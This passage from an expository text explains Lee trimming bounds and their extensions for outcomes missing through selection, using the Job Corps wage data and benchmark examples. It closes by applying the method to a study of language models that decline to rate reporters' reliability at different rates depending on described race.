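The worst-case bounds are so wide here because 43.4% of the control arm and 39.3% of the programme arm had no wage. With trimming, the analyst doesn't fill in any wages, and the width depends on the difference between the arms' employment rates, which is only 4.1 points. The worst-case bounds cover all applicants, but the trimming bounds leave out 43% of them, so the two intervals are for different quantities. The trimming bounds are narrower partly because of this exclusion and partly because of the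 assumption that selection runs in only one direction.

### Why nobody can narrow the range without another assumption

The mathematics behind trimming comes from Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), which considers data where some records come from the wrong population and the analyst can't tell which. Suppose the share of bad records has a known upper limit and the good records are a fair sample of the right population. That population's average is then lowest if the bad records are the ones with the highest values, and highest if they are the ones with the lowest.

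The programme arm's workers are a mixture of this kind, with the always-employed as the "good" records and people who have jobs because of the offer as the "bad" ones. With faulty data, the analyst has to assume a limit on the share of bad records, but in a job-training experiment with one-directional selection, the analyst can calculate the share from the two arms' employment rates.

Trimming bounds, like worst-case bounds on a single rate, are sharp. The always-employed make up 93.2% of the programme arm's workers, so their average wage cannot exceed that of the best-paid 93.2%. The upper bound cannot be any lower, because the wages and employment rates are consistent with the best-paid 93.2% being the always-employed. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, and different mixtures of high-paid and low-paid workers produce all the values in between.

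Lee compares his upper bound with a looser one from Alan Krueger and Diane Whitmore's study of class sizes in Tennessee. Schools had randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes, and the study compared their later scores on college entrance tests, which not everyone took. For their bound, Krueger and Whitmore multiplied the small-class average by the ratio of the two test-taking rates, then subtracted the regular-class average. This amounts to assuming that the extra pupils who took the test because of small classes all scored zero. Trimming assumes instead that they got the lowest scores observed among pupils in small classes, so its upper bound can't be higher and will usually be lower.

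Unlike worst-case bounds, trimming also works for the average of an outcome without an upper limit, because the analyst only drops recorded values and never has to fill in missing ones. Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), an earlier version of their article, gives a formula for trimming bounds on any quantile, including the median. With a trimming share of 6.8%, the median wage of the always-employed with an offer is between the 46.6th and 53.4th percentiles of the programme arm's recorded wages. A few very high wages could move the bounds on the average a long way but would not affect the bounds on the median.

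### Outcomes "truncated by death"

Statisticians reached similar bounds by a different route. Zhang and Rubin (2003) studied outcomes that they called "truncated by death", which are undefined rather than hidden. In their example from education, a pupil who has left school has no final test score. They derived bounds for the effect of a treatment within groups like the four in the table above.

Lee started from the standard economic model, in which everyone has a market wage that an employer would offer them, and researchers see it only if the person takes a job. A jobless person's wage is therefore hidden, whereas Zhang and Rubin hold that it doesn't exist. Trimming works either way, but worst-case bounds make sense only if the wage is hidden.

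*Sharp Bounds on the Causal Effects in Randomized Experiments with "Truncation-by-Death"* (Imai, 2008) treats the survivors in each arm as contaminated data and uses Horowitz and Manski's result to prove that Zhang and Rubin's bounds are sharp. Under one-directional selection, its formula for the average effect is the same as Lee's.

Imai also derives bounds under the assumption that people who would survive in either arm tend to have better outcomes than people who would survive in only one. For Job Corps, the assumption is that the always-employed tend to earn more than people who have jobs because of the offer. The lowest possible effect is then the untrimmed difference between the arms, and the range in week 208 becomes 3.4% to 9.3%. Lee finds this assumption more plausible than the reverse, because people on the margin of taking a job have the lowest wages in a simple model of work decisions,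 and because the characteristics that predicted higher wages in the Job Corps data also predicted employment.

### Five dates, and the week when employment was equal

Lee repeated the calculation for earlier weeks:

| Week | In work, control arm | In work, programme arm | Trimming share | Difference without trimming | Trimming bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42.2% | 34.2% | 18.9% | 0.022 | −0.074 to 0.127 |
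| 90 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.03% | 0.043 | 0.042 to 0.043 |
| 135 | 51.7% | 54.5% | 5.1% | 0.028 | −0.016 to 0.076 |
| 180 | 54.0% | 58.3% | 7.2% | 0.026 | −0.033 to 0.087 |
| 208 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 6.8% | 0.034 | −0.019 to 0.093 |

In week 45 the control arm had more workers, so Lee trimmed the control arm's wages. The week 45 bounds assume that the offer put nobody into work, whereas the week 208 bounds assume that it kept nobody out of work. The always-employed can also be different people at each date, so the rows don't show how one fixed group's wages changed over time.

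The bounds are by far the narrowest at week 90, even though 54% of people had no wage, because employment was nearly identical in the two arms and almost nothing had to be trimmed. Taken literally, the bounds imply an effect of about 4%.

This precision depends entirely on one-directional selection. Equal employment rates mean that the offer put as many people into work as it kept out. Under one-directional selection, one of those numbers is zero, so both are. Everyone in work in one arm would then have been in work in the other, and the plain comparison of wages would be fair. Without the assumption, the offer could have put 500 people into work and kept 500 others out, leaving the employment rates equal but the two sets of workers different.

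The same thing can happen with two language models. Suppose models C and D each answer 60 of 100 items, including 40 that both answer. Each gets 20 of the 40 shared items right. Of its other 20 items, C gets all 20 right and D gets 4. C's answered-only rate is 67% and D's is 40%, even though they answer equally often and do equally well on the shared items.

One-directional selection is hard to believe in week 90. It would mean that Job Corps, which had lowered employment a year earlier and would raise it a year later, was changing nobody's employment that week. Lee partially checked the assumption by comparing the backgrounds of the two sets of workers, which should be similar if they are the same kind of people. He found no significant differences in sex, age, or pre-experiment education, income, arrests and work history (p = 0.85). But this check can't detect a failure of the assumption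 if the people the offer put into work resemble the people it kept out of work. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, later found that the assumption fails in the Job Corps data.

Sampling error is also larger than the week 90 bounds suggest. The trimming share is close to zero but has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Allowing for that error gives a confidence interval of −0.4% to 9.2%, compared with 2.0% to 6.5% for the untrimmed difference. When the two arms have nearly equal employment, chance can also lead an analyst to trim the wrong one. Lee recommends reporting the untrimmed difference as well, and suggests combining the two intervals as a cautious option.

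### Successes and failures

Many outcomes, unlike wages, have only two values, so there is no spread to trim. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog describes a business plan competition in which one outcome was whether each business survived. The control group's dropout rate from the follow-up was 11.8 percentage points higher than the treatment group's. Lee ranks tied values in an arbitrary order and then drops the required number from one end. With successes and failures, this means dropping successes to get the lower bound and failures to get the upper bound.

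Take the arm that answers more. Let p be its answered-only rate, and let q be the share of its answered items that are always-answered. Under one-directional selection, q is the lower answer rate divided by the higher one. Let r be the success rate on the always-answered items and m the rate on the extra items that only this arm answers. Then:

p = q × r + (1 − q) × m

The analyst knows p and q and wants r. The value of r is lowest when m is 1, meaning that every extra item was a success, and highest when m is 0. Since r must also be between 0 and 1:

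max(0, (p − 1 + q)/q) ≤ r ≤ min(1, p/q)

Horowitz and Manski give the same formula for contaminated data, with 1 − q as the share of bad records.

In the running example, model A got 63 of its 90 answers right and model B got 48 of its 60. If A answers every item B answers, q is 60/90, or 2/3, and the analyst must drop 30 of A's 90 results. Dropping 30 right answers leaves 33 right out of 60, or 55%. Dropping all 27 wrong answers and three right ones leaves 60 right out of 60, or 100%. A's success rate on the always-answered items is therefore between 55% and 100%.

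B's answers need no trimming, because A would also answer all of those items. On them, B's rate is 80% and A's is between 55% and 100%, so B minus A is between −20 and +25 points. This range includes both the published 10-point lead for B and a 20-point lead for A.

The bounds depend heavily on how close the two answer rates are. With an answered-only rate of 70%, as for A, they would be:

| Always-answered share of answers (q) | Bounds on success rate for always-answered items |
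|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 95% | 68–74% |
| 90% | 67–78% |
| 80% | 62.5–87.5% |
| 67% | 55–100% |
| 50% | 40–100% |
| 30% | 0–100% |

This is why trimming helps a lot with Job Corps but only a little with models A and B. Job Corps changed the employment rate by 4.1 points, whereas A's answer rate is 30 points higher than B's, so trimming might remove a third of A's answers. The two models' worst-case bounds on the full set are −25 to +25 points, only slightly wider than the trimming bounds of −20 to +25.

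The upper bound on A's rate is its number of right answers divided by B's number of answers, capped at 100%. So B is certainly better on the always-answered items if it has more right answers in total than A. A is certainly better on those items if it has fewer wrong answers in total than B. Neither condition holds here, because A has 63 right and 27 wrong, and B has 48 right and 12 wrong.

A further assumption like Imai's could narrow the range. If A does at least as well on the items both models answer as on the 30 that only A answers, its rate on the shared items is at least 70%. B minus A is then between −20 and +10 points, so B's lead is at most the published gap. The assumption is reasonable if B skips items because they are hard, but it could be wrong if B refuses easy items on sensitive subjects.

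Assuming one-directional selection also requires a reason, because the totals can contradict it only if the arm that should answer more answers less. A's and B's totals are consistent with the assumption, but they are equally consistent with an overlap of only 50 items. The assumption is easier to defend for one model with two prompts, if the only difference is that one prompt invites the model to say "I don't know", than for two models from companies with different filters. An evaluator with item-by-item records can check the assumption directly and doesn't need to trim.

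### Whether the always-employed are worth studying

Trimming bounds cover only the effect on the always-employed. In week 208, 4.1% of applicants had jobs because of the offer. They have a wage with an offer and none without one, so there is nothing to compare it with. Another 39.3% would have no wage in either arm. If their wages exist but are hidden, an analyst could calculate worst-case bounds for them, but Lee notes that this would require no data. The interval would run from the largest conceivable loss to the largest conceivable gain. For models A and B, the bounds also don't show how B would do on the 40 items it skipped.

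Critics can fairly ask why anyone should care about such a group. Gonçalves and colleagues note that researchers can't tell which patients are always-survivors without strong assumptions, so a doctor who learns that a treatment helps always-survivors doesn't know whether a given patient is one. Membership also depends on the comparison, so replacing model B with another model can change which items are always answered even if A's answers stay the same. And the group leaves out the people Job Corps brought into work, who may have gained the most from it, so Manski's objection to narrow groups applies here too.

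Lee replies that it depends on the purpose. Under his assumptions, the data are informative about the wage effect only for the always-employed. They are also the right group for his question, which is whether Job Corps raised hourly pay or only put more people into work. Including people whose employment changed because of the offer would mix the two effects. In Imai's case, where death truncates outcomes, the effect is not even defined except for people who would survive either way.

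Researchers can include everyone by measuring total earnings instead of hourly wages. Most evaluations of training programmes do this, counting people without jobs as earning zero. A government deciding whether the programme is worth its cost of about $14,000 per participant needs the effect on total earnings more than the effect on hourly pay. But the effect on total earnings doesn't show how much of any gain comes from better pay and how much from more work.

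Gonçalves and colleagues mention another alternative, "conditional separable effects", which Mats Stensrud and co-authors proposed. A researcher imagines splitting a treatment into a part that affects survival and a part that affects the outcome, then studies the outcome part alone. For Job Corps, the parts might be help with finding a job and vocational training. This avoids defining a group by what its members would do in both arms, but it requires a believable way to split the treatment, and vocational training probably also helps people find jobs.

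Lee's reply is persuasive for explaining why a result changed but much weaker for deciding what to choose. An engineer testing whether a new prompt improves a model's answers, as opposed to changing which items it answers, needs the difference on always-answered items. But a buyer whose staff will submit all 100 items has more use for the share of the 100 that the model answers correctly.

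## The job-training data again: background information and selection in both directions

Lee's bounds for week 208 assume that the offer of a place in Job Corps did not stop anyone from working. If so, every kind of applicant should have an employment rate at least as high in the programme arm as in the control arm, apart from chance differences. Semenova checked this using 5,177 covariates that she built from applicants' answers in an interview shortly after random assignment.

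### Groups that moved in opposite directions

For each week, Semenova used applicants' covariates to estimate each person's chance of being employed with an offer of training and without one. In the first weeks, when many people were still in training, she found no sign that the offer raised employment for any group. The estimated effect was positive for nearly half of the applicants by week 104 and for about three quarters by week 208.

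Those shares come from a regression model, which can easily get the sign of a small effect wrong. Semenova therefore also ran a test that doesn't need the model. She divided the applicants into a few groups by background, compared employment in the two arms within each group, and tested whether any group's difference had the wrong sign by more than chance would explain. In several periods, some groups moved in the opposite direction to the average:

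| Weeks | Average effect on employment | Groups with a significant effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60–89 | Negative | Applicants who had recently received welfare payments for families with children, and those with middling incomes and earnings |
| 117–152 | Positive | Applicants who said that getting away from their community was very important and who smoked marijuana or hashish a few times a month |
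| 153–186 | Positive | Applicants whose most recent arrest was less than 12 months earlier |

In each of these periods the offer put some people into work and kept others out, so the assumption that selection runs in only one direction is false for either direction. The test doesn't show how many people moved each way. Nor does it show that Lee's bounds miss the true effect, since they can contain it even when their assumption is false. The groups in the table differ from one period to the next, and if the same data guided the choice of groups, the significance levels somewhat overstate the evidence. Still, the pattern fits a programme that takes people out of the job market and later helps many of them back in.

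Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because opposite effects within a group could cancel out, as they could across the whole sample in week 90.

### Letting the direction depend on background

Semenova replaces Lee's assumption with a weaker one, conditional monotonicity. Among people with the same covariates, the offer can move employment in only one direction, but the direction can differ between groups. The analyst trims the programme arm's wages in groups where the offer raised employment and the control arm's wages in groups where it lowered employment.

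The last step is to average the groups' bounds, giving each group a weight equal to its number of always-employed people. Write s₁(x) for the employment rate with an offer among people with covariates x, and s₀(x) for the rate without one. The always-employed share of that group is the smaller of the two rates, so:

overall bound = average of [bound(x) × min(s₀(x), s₁(x))] / average of min(s₀(x), s₁(x))

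Models C and D from the previous section show what this repairs. Each answered 60 of 100 items, so an analyst who assumed one-directional selection would trim nothing and put D 27 points behind C. In fact they did equally well on the 40 items that both answered. Suppose half the items are medical and half are legal:

| Subject | C answered | C right | D answered | D right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
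| Legal | 20 | 10 | 40 | 14 |

If C answers every medical item that D answers, the analyst drops 20 of C's 40 medical results, which leaves C with between 10 and 20 right out of 20. D has 10 right, so D is between 0 and 10 items behind. If D answers every legal item that C answers, the analyst drops 20 of D's legal results, which leaves D with between 0 and 14 right against C's 10. Over the 40 always-answered items, D minus C is between −20 and +4 items, or −50 and +10 points, a wide range that includes the true difference of zero.

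The same data can't test conditional monotonicity, because the analyst has already used every recorded characteristic to form the groups. Semenova acknowledges this and adds that "untestable does not mean true". A new characteristic could split one of the groups into two parts in which training affects selection in opposite directions.

### Why covariates narrow the bounds

Covariates can also help when selection really does run in one direction. Suppose that 50 of the items given to models A and B are easy and 50 are hard:

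| Difficulty | A answered | A right | B answered | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 50 | 43 |
| Hard | 40 | 18 | 10 | 5 |

The totals are the same as before. Both models answered every easy item, so those results need no trimming, and B got two fewer right than A. On the hard items, if A answered everything B answered, the analyst has to drop 30 of A's 40 results. A could have anywhere from none to all of the remaining 10 right, and B has five right, so B's lead on the hard items is between −5 and +5.

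Adding the two groups gives B a lead of between −7 and +3 items out of 60, or about −12 to +5 points. Without the split, the range was −20 to +25 points. Its upper end required A to have got all 30 of its extra items right. The split rules that out, because all 30 are hard and A got only 18 hard items right.

Lee proved that splitting by covariates can never widen the true bounds if selection is one-directional. How much the bounds narrow depends on the covariate. Sorting the items by the first letter of the question would probably leave the range almost unchanged, because that letter poorly predicts which items B skipped or which ones A got right.

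### Using thousands of covariates

Lee combined 28 characteristics into a predicted wage and used it to sort applicants into five groups. In Semenova's replication for week 208, this narrowed the bounds on the difference in log wages from [−0.020, 0.095] to [−0.014, 0.084]. Sorting into many more groups becomes impossible because every group needs workers from both arms.

Semenova instead uses regressions to estimate, for any set of characteristics, the chance of having a job in each arm and the wage at which trimming should start. With thousands of covariates, an ordinary regression would mostly fit noise, so she uses the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. The lasso works well if only a few covariates matter, an assumption called sparsity.

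The penalty biases the estimates, and this bias would carry over into the bounds. If the regression overstated some applicants' chance of having a job without an offer, the method would count too many of them as always-employed and keep too many wages from the programme arm. The surplus wages would be close to the cut-off, so Semenova adds a correction equal to the cut-off wage multiplied by the gap between actual and predicted employment in the control arm. On average this cancels the surplus. The remaining error depends on products of the original errors, so halving those errors cuts it to about a quarter. She also splits the sample in half and uses regressions fitted on each half to make predictions for the other, so that nobody's own wage influences their predictions.

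Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, narrow trimming bounds with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

Semenova's theory doesn't cover outcomes with only two values, so an evaluator with right-or-wrong results can use the group-by-group arithmetic above but not her method for many covariates. The theory also requires a clear gap between each person's chances of employment in the two arms, because otherwise the method may trim the wrong arm for some people. This condition is hard to accept for week 90, when the average effect on employment was almost zero.

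### Week 90 without Lee's assumption

Week 90 was the only one of Lee's five dates with a statistically significant effect on wages. Semenova's estimates for that week, as differences in log wages, are:

| Direction of selection | Covariates | Bounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | None | 0.048 to 0.049 | 0.011 to 0.081 |
| Same for everyone | Lee's five groups | 0.036 to 0.048 | 0.011 to 0.075 |
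| Varies | 28, used only for the direction | −0.027 to 0.111 | −0.058 to 0.142 |
| Varies | 28, used throughout | −0.005 to 0.091 | −0.054 to 0.135 |
| Varies | 15, which the lasso chose from thousands | 0.040 to 0.046 | 0.001 to 0.078 |
| Varies | The same 15, treated as if chosen in advance | 0.041 to 0.059 | −0.019 to 0.112 |

The top row replicates Lee's bounds, which were 0.042 to 0.043 in his own analysis. The second row should lie inside the first, but it is almost entirely below it. In one of Lee's five groups, the control arm had the higher employment rate, so the method required keeping more than 100% of the programme arm's wages. The calculation capped the share at 99.9%. The cap is reasonable if the control arm's higher rate was due to chance, but the offer may instead have lowered employment in that group.

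In the third row, the direction of selection can vary, and the bounds are about 100 times as wide as in the first row. The fifth row recovers most of the lost precision. Semenova explains that people's schooling and reasons for joining the program predict employment well, while past earnings, household income and sex predict wages.

An effect of 4.0% to 4.6% is much less secure than the finding that the offer moved employment in both directions. The interval in the fifth row only just excludes zero, and it depends on sparsity. The interval in the last row doesn't depend on sparsity, but it includes zero even though it ignores the uncertainty in choosing the 15 covariates. The method also estimates the two bounds separately and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so chance can make the range look too narrow. A 2023 version of the paper described the effect as nearly point-identified,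 meaning that the data almost fix a single value. The abstract of Semenova's May 2025 revision says only that covariates tighten the bounds.

Semenova also extends trimming to several outcomes at once, so she can study wage growth. She restricts the comparison to people who would have a job in both week 104 and week 208, with or without an offer. Without an offer, their wages grew by 15% between those weeks. The offer changed that growth by between −11 and +11 percentage points, so it could have helped or hurt.

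### Bounds with no assumption about direction

Some evaluators have no useful covariates and no reason to believe that selection runs in one direction. They can still work out the smallest possible number of always-answered items. Model A skipped 10 items and model B skipped 40, so at most 50 items are missing an answer from one or both models. The other 50 or more have answers from both. As a share of all items:

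always-answered share ≥ A's answer rate + B's answer rate − 1 = 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5

The analyst now has to trim both models' results. Dropping 40 of A's 90 results leaves between 23 and 50 right out of 50, and dropping 10 of B's 60 leaves between 38 and 48. B is therefore between 12 items behind A (38 − 50) and 25 items ahead (48 − 23), so B minus A is between −24 and +50 percentage points. The overlap could be as large as 60 items, but a larger overlap would only give a narrower range inside this one.

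The split into easy and hard items helps even more here. Both models answered all 50 easy items, so the overlap there is exactly 50. On the hard items, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 10. The most extreme results occur when the hard-item overlap is 5, where B's lead on the 55 shared items is between −7 and +3.

| Assumption about direction | Totals only | Easy and hard items separately |
|---|---|---|
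| A answers everything B answers | −20 to +25 points | −12 to +5 points |
| None | −24 to +50 points | −13 to +5 points |

When the difficulty of each item is recorded, dropping the assumption loosens the bounds by only about one point, because most of the shared items come from a group that both models answered in full. Publishing answer rates and scores by topic or difficulty may therefore help readers more than arguing for one-directional selection.

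If the two answer rates add up to 100% or less, there may be no always-answered items at all, and the method gives no useful bounds. The method can also fail when the rates add up to more than 100%. C and D each answered 60% of the items, so both answered at least 20 of the same items, but given their totals, either model could have gotten all 20 right while the other got none. In Job Corps, the week 208 employment rates were 56.6% and 60.7%, so the always-employed make up at least 17.3% of applicants. An analyst would have to drop about 70% of the wages in each arm.

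Lee and Liu (2025), in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection*, show that for any number of arms, the share of items answered under every arm is at least the sum of the answer rates, minus the number of arms, plus one. (The first author is Ying-Ying Lee, not David Lee.) If a model answers 90% of the items under each of five prompts, it answers at least 50% of them under all five. At 80% per prompt, the minimum falls to zero.

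### Selection that runs mostly in one direction

A few exceptions to one-directional selection, which many analysts believe is nearly true, can be enough to make trimming bounds wrong. Okamoto (2024), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, invents a treatment that has no effect on anyone's outcome but changes whose outcomes researchers observe. They would observe 47.5% of people whether or not they were treated, 30% only if treated, 2.5% only if untreated and 20% in neither case. The people observed only if treated have higher outcomes than those observed either way. Lee's bounds are 0.02 to 1.46, which exclude the true effect of zero.

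Okamoto's alternative, "stochastic monotonicity", consists of two assumptions. The first is that at least some share chosen by the analyst, such as 95%, of the people observed in the arm with fewer outcomes would also be observed in the other arm. The second is that the exceptions have the same distribution of outcomes as everyone else observed in the arm with fewer outcomes, so that arm needs no trimming. In the other arm, the analyst keeps 95% of the share that Lee's method would keep. The bounds in the invented case become −0.04 to 1.53, which include zero.

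For models A and B, a minimum of 95% means that A answered at least 57 of B's 60 items. By the second part of the assumption, B's success rate on those 57 is still 80%. A got between 30 and 57 of them right, so B minus A is between −20 and +27 points, only slightly wider than with exact one-directional selection. With the smallest possible overlap of 50 items, the upper limit would be +34 with the second part of the assumption and +50 without it. The second part would be reasonable if A's filter blocked a few of B's items more or less at random, but not if A abstained on those items because they were hard.

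An analyst can't determine the right minimum from the data, but can check what a given minimum implies. If A answered only 57 of the items B answered, it must have answered 33 of the 40 that B skipped, compared with 30 if there were no exceptions. Okamoto suggests trying several minimums to see when a conclusion changes.

Trimming also allows some strange distributions. Under Lee's lower bound, always-employed people have every wage up to a cut-off and none above it. Okamoto narrows the bounds by assuming that outcomes among the always-observed, in the arm that needs trimming, are symmetric around their average. The weaker assumption that their average equals their median is enough. If the always-observed make up a share q of the recorded outcomes in that arm, their median is at the q/2 quantile when they have the lowest outcomes and at the 1 − q/2 quantile when they have the highest. Since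 their average is assumed to equal their median, these limits also bound the average. Test scores and log wages often look roughly symmetric, but right-or-wrong results almost never have an average equal to their median, so the assumption is of little use for them.

Okamoto applies both ideas to an experiment by Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian on Mindspark, an after-school programme with personalised computer-based teaching. In the experiment, 314 students won places by lottery and 305 lost. By the final test, 15.3% of the winners and 10.5% of the losers had dropped out. Muralidharan and colleagues assumed that any student who would take the test after winning would also take it after losing. They had a good reason, since losers would get free access to the programme later if they took the test. But some losers may have found other tutoring and lost interest, or their parents may have forgotten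 the test date.

The outcome is the gain in test score over the experiment, and the table gives the effect of winning a place, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Assumptions | Maths | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0.291 to 0.494 (0.153 to 0.627) | 0.110 to 0.293 (−0.019 to 0.423) |
| No exceptions, average equals median | 0.364 to 0.424 (0.227 to 0.563) | 0.121 to 0.180 (0.010 to 0.294) |
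| Up to 5% exceptions | 0.222 to 0.543 (0.091 to 0.672) | 0.048 to 0.357 (−0.075 to 0.476) |
| Up to 5% exceptions, average equals median | 0.306 to 0.477 (0.176 to 0.610) | 0.096 to 0.196 (−0.010 to 0.308) |

The programme raised maths scores under all four sets of assumptions. For Hindi, the confidence interval excludes zero only under the assumptions that there are no exceptions and that the average equals the median. Okamoto defends the second assumption by arguing that the software adapts to each student and that Muralidharan and colleagues found little evidence that gains differed among different kinds of students. This makes the second assumption plausible, but the Hindi result also needs the first, which a few forgetful parents could violate.

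### Treatments that vary by degree

Job Corps participants also completed different amounts of training. Lee and Liu studied 4,024 people who completed at least 40 hours, and compared their weekly earnings in the fourth year across amounts from 40 hours (one week) to 2,400 hours (fifteen months). The always-employed in this comparison are the people who would have a job regardless of how much training in that range they completed.

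To find the share of people who are always employed, Lee and Liu assume that there is a "sufficient treatment value", an amount of training such that anyone who would have a job after it would also have a job after any other amount. This value must be the amount with the lowest employment rate. In these data, that was 40 hours, after which 80.8% had jobs, so the always-employed make up 80.8% of the sample. At any other amount, the analyst keeps a share of the recorded earnings equal to 80.8% divided by the employment rate at that amount. The assumption allows for someone who would have a job after 500 hours but not after 40 or 1,000, so extra hours don't always have to help.

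This assumption is partly testable, because employment should be lowest at the same amount of training in every group of participants. If that amount differs between groups, Lee and Liu can let the sufficient value depend on covariates, much as Semenova does with the direction of selection. They also offer a weaker version, in which anyone who would have a job after both 40 and 2,400 hours would have one after any amount in between. The always-employed share could then be as low as 65.8%, and the bounds are wider.

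Without covariates, training for fifteen months instead of one week raised log weekly earnings by between 0.054 and 0.281, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.251 to 0.543. With covariates, Lee and Liu find that training for nine months instead of a week and a half raised them by at least 0.224, or about 25%, which is significant at the 5% level. They also apply the method to the Civilian Conservation Corps, a youth employment programme of the Great Depression, and find that serving for fourteen months instead of three raised the average age at death by at least 1.17 years.

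The Job Corps result is weaker evidence about training than Lee's comparison, because training offers were random but the length of time people stayed was not. Lee and Liu have to assume that, among people with the same covariates, the amount of training was as good as random. People who stay for nine months may be more persistent in ways that the interview didn't record, and persistence could also raise their earnings. Trimming deals with the missing earnings of people without jobs but can't correct for this difference in persistence.

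## Trimming applied to language models that decline to assess some people

A language model that helps with hiring or content moderation has to weigh what people report, and it may judge some people's reliability but decline to judge others'. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the race in a person's description affects whether the model judges that person and how reliable it judges them to be. They used Lee's trimming method to compare the judgements. Each run of the test, called a session, is an item. The descriptions are the arms, and a session is unscored if the model declines to judge the person.

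### Two urns and a reporter

In each session, the model judges which of two urns somebody is drawing chips from. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other holds the same majority of blue ones. The prompt gives the proportions, the prior probability of each urn and the colour of one drawn chip. A simulated participant, the reporter, then draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't say so. The model must rate the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1, justify the rating in two or three sentences, and update its estimate of which urn is in use.

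Bayes' rule gives the exact value of a report. If a share p of the red urn's chips are red and the reporter tells the truth with probability q, then:

probability of a red report from the red urn = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

probability of a red report from the blue urn = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The report should multiply the odds on the red urn by the ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose p is 0.7, the urns are equally likely at the start, and the model's own chip is red, so the red urn is 70% likely. A red report raises this to 79% if the reporter's reliability is 0.8 and to 73% if it is 0.6. If the reliability is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 70%.

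Arnold and colleagues tested 22 descriptions of the reporter in the prompt: "another participant" with no further detail, four with an irrelevant trait such as being left-handed, nine with a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality, and eight that combined Black or white with a gender and a status, such as "a Black male professor". They ran 30 sessions per description on each of ten model configurations, for a total of 6,600.

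Four of the configurations used two OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 series, Luna and Terra, with reasoning effort set to either low or high. The *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family and Terra as a capable lower-cost option. The experiment did not include the flagship, Sol. The other six configurations used Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each ran at two effort levels, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in a single configuration, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at low effort.

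### Declining and mild distrust

Arnold and colleagues count a stated reliability of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter. In every configuration, at most 1.4% of sessions fell between 0.5 and 0.6, though many answers would be expected just above 0.5 if models used it only to express the strongest distrust. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged models to use it as a label, so the researchers repeated the test without the definition. Models declined less often, but they still answered exactly 0.5 in 11.7% of sessions and never answered between 0.5 and 0.6.

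The gap in the answers is good evidence that models make an all-or-nothing choice. It is less clear that an answer of 0.5 should count as missing. Someone who knows nothing about a reporter, and considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely, should answer 0.5, the average. Several of the models' justifications reason this way, concluding from the lack of a track record that a true report and a false one are equally likely. If 0.5 is a real answer, no session is unscored, and comparing averages is enough. Trimming is needed only if a model that declines would otherwise have made a judgement.

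### How the declines change the comparison

The largest racial difference in declining was in Luna at high effort. The figures below pool five Black descriptions and five white ones, with 150 sessions on each side:

| Luna, high effort | Black-described | White-described | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions declined | 46% | 9% | +37 points |
| Average reliability when assessed | 0.85 | 0.81 | +0.041 |
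| Average loss from declining | 0.162 | 0.027 | +0.135 |
| Average reliability over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.094 |

The third row is what Arnold and colleagues call the invisibilization deficit, after a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of a society's picture of itself. Each decline replaces the group's average reliability, d, with 0.5. If the model declines a share π of sessions, the average loss is:

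deficit = π × (d − 0.5)

The overall difference is the difference among assessed reporters minus the difference in deficits, or 0.041 − 0.135 = −0.094. An auditor who looked only at assessed reporters would conclude that Luna slightly favours Black people, but across all sessions it gives their reports less weight. The two parts can also cancel out. Luna declined to assess the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white one in 10%, but both averaged 0.77 overall, so an audit of average trust would show no difference between them.

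The deficit assumes that Luna's trust in each declined session would have equalled the average of the assessed ones. If Luna would have stated anything from 0.5 to 1 in the sessions it declined, the worst-case bounds on the difference in trust, had it assessed everyone, are −0.14 to +0.14. The overall difference of −0.094 doesn't depend on this assumption, since it uses the weight that each report received. Part of the 0.135 difference in deficits comes from Luna's higher trust in the Black-described reporters it did assess, because each decline then adds more to their deficit. With equal trust at the white-described average, the difference would be about 0.116.

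Researchers who test people for discrimination have faced the same problem. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalysed an experiment in which election officials received a question about voting from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the Latino senders and 70.5% of the others. Among the replies, those to Latino senders were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference that chance could explain. When Coppock counted a missing reply as unfriendly, the difference grew to 6.1 points and became statistically significant. Including Luna's declines changes the result more, reversing the direction of the difference.

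The other configurations behaved quite differently from Luna:

| Configuration | Declined, Black-described | Declined, white-described | Reliability when assessed, Black-described | Reliability when assessed, white-described | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
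| Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

### Rebuilding the bounds

Luna's higher average trust rating for Black-described reporters could result from its declining to assess those it would have rated lowest. Trimming tests how large this effect could be.

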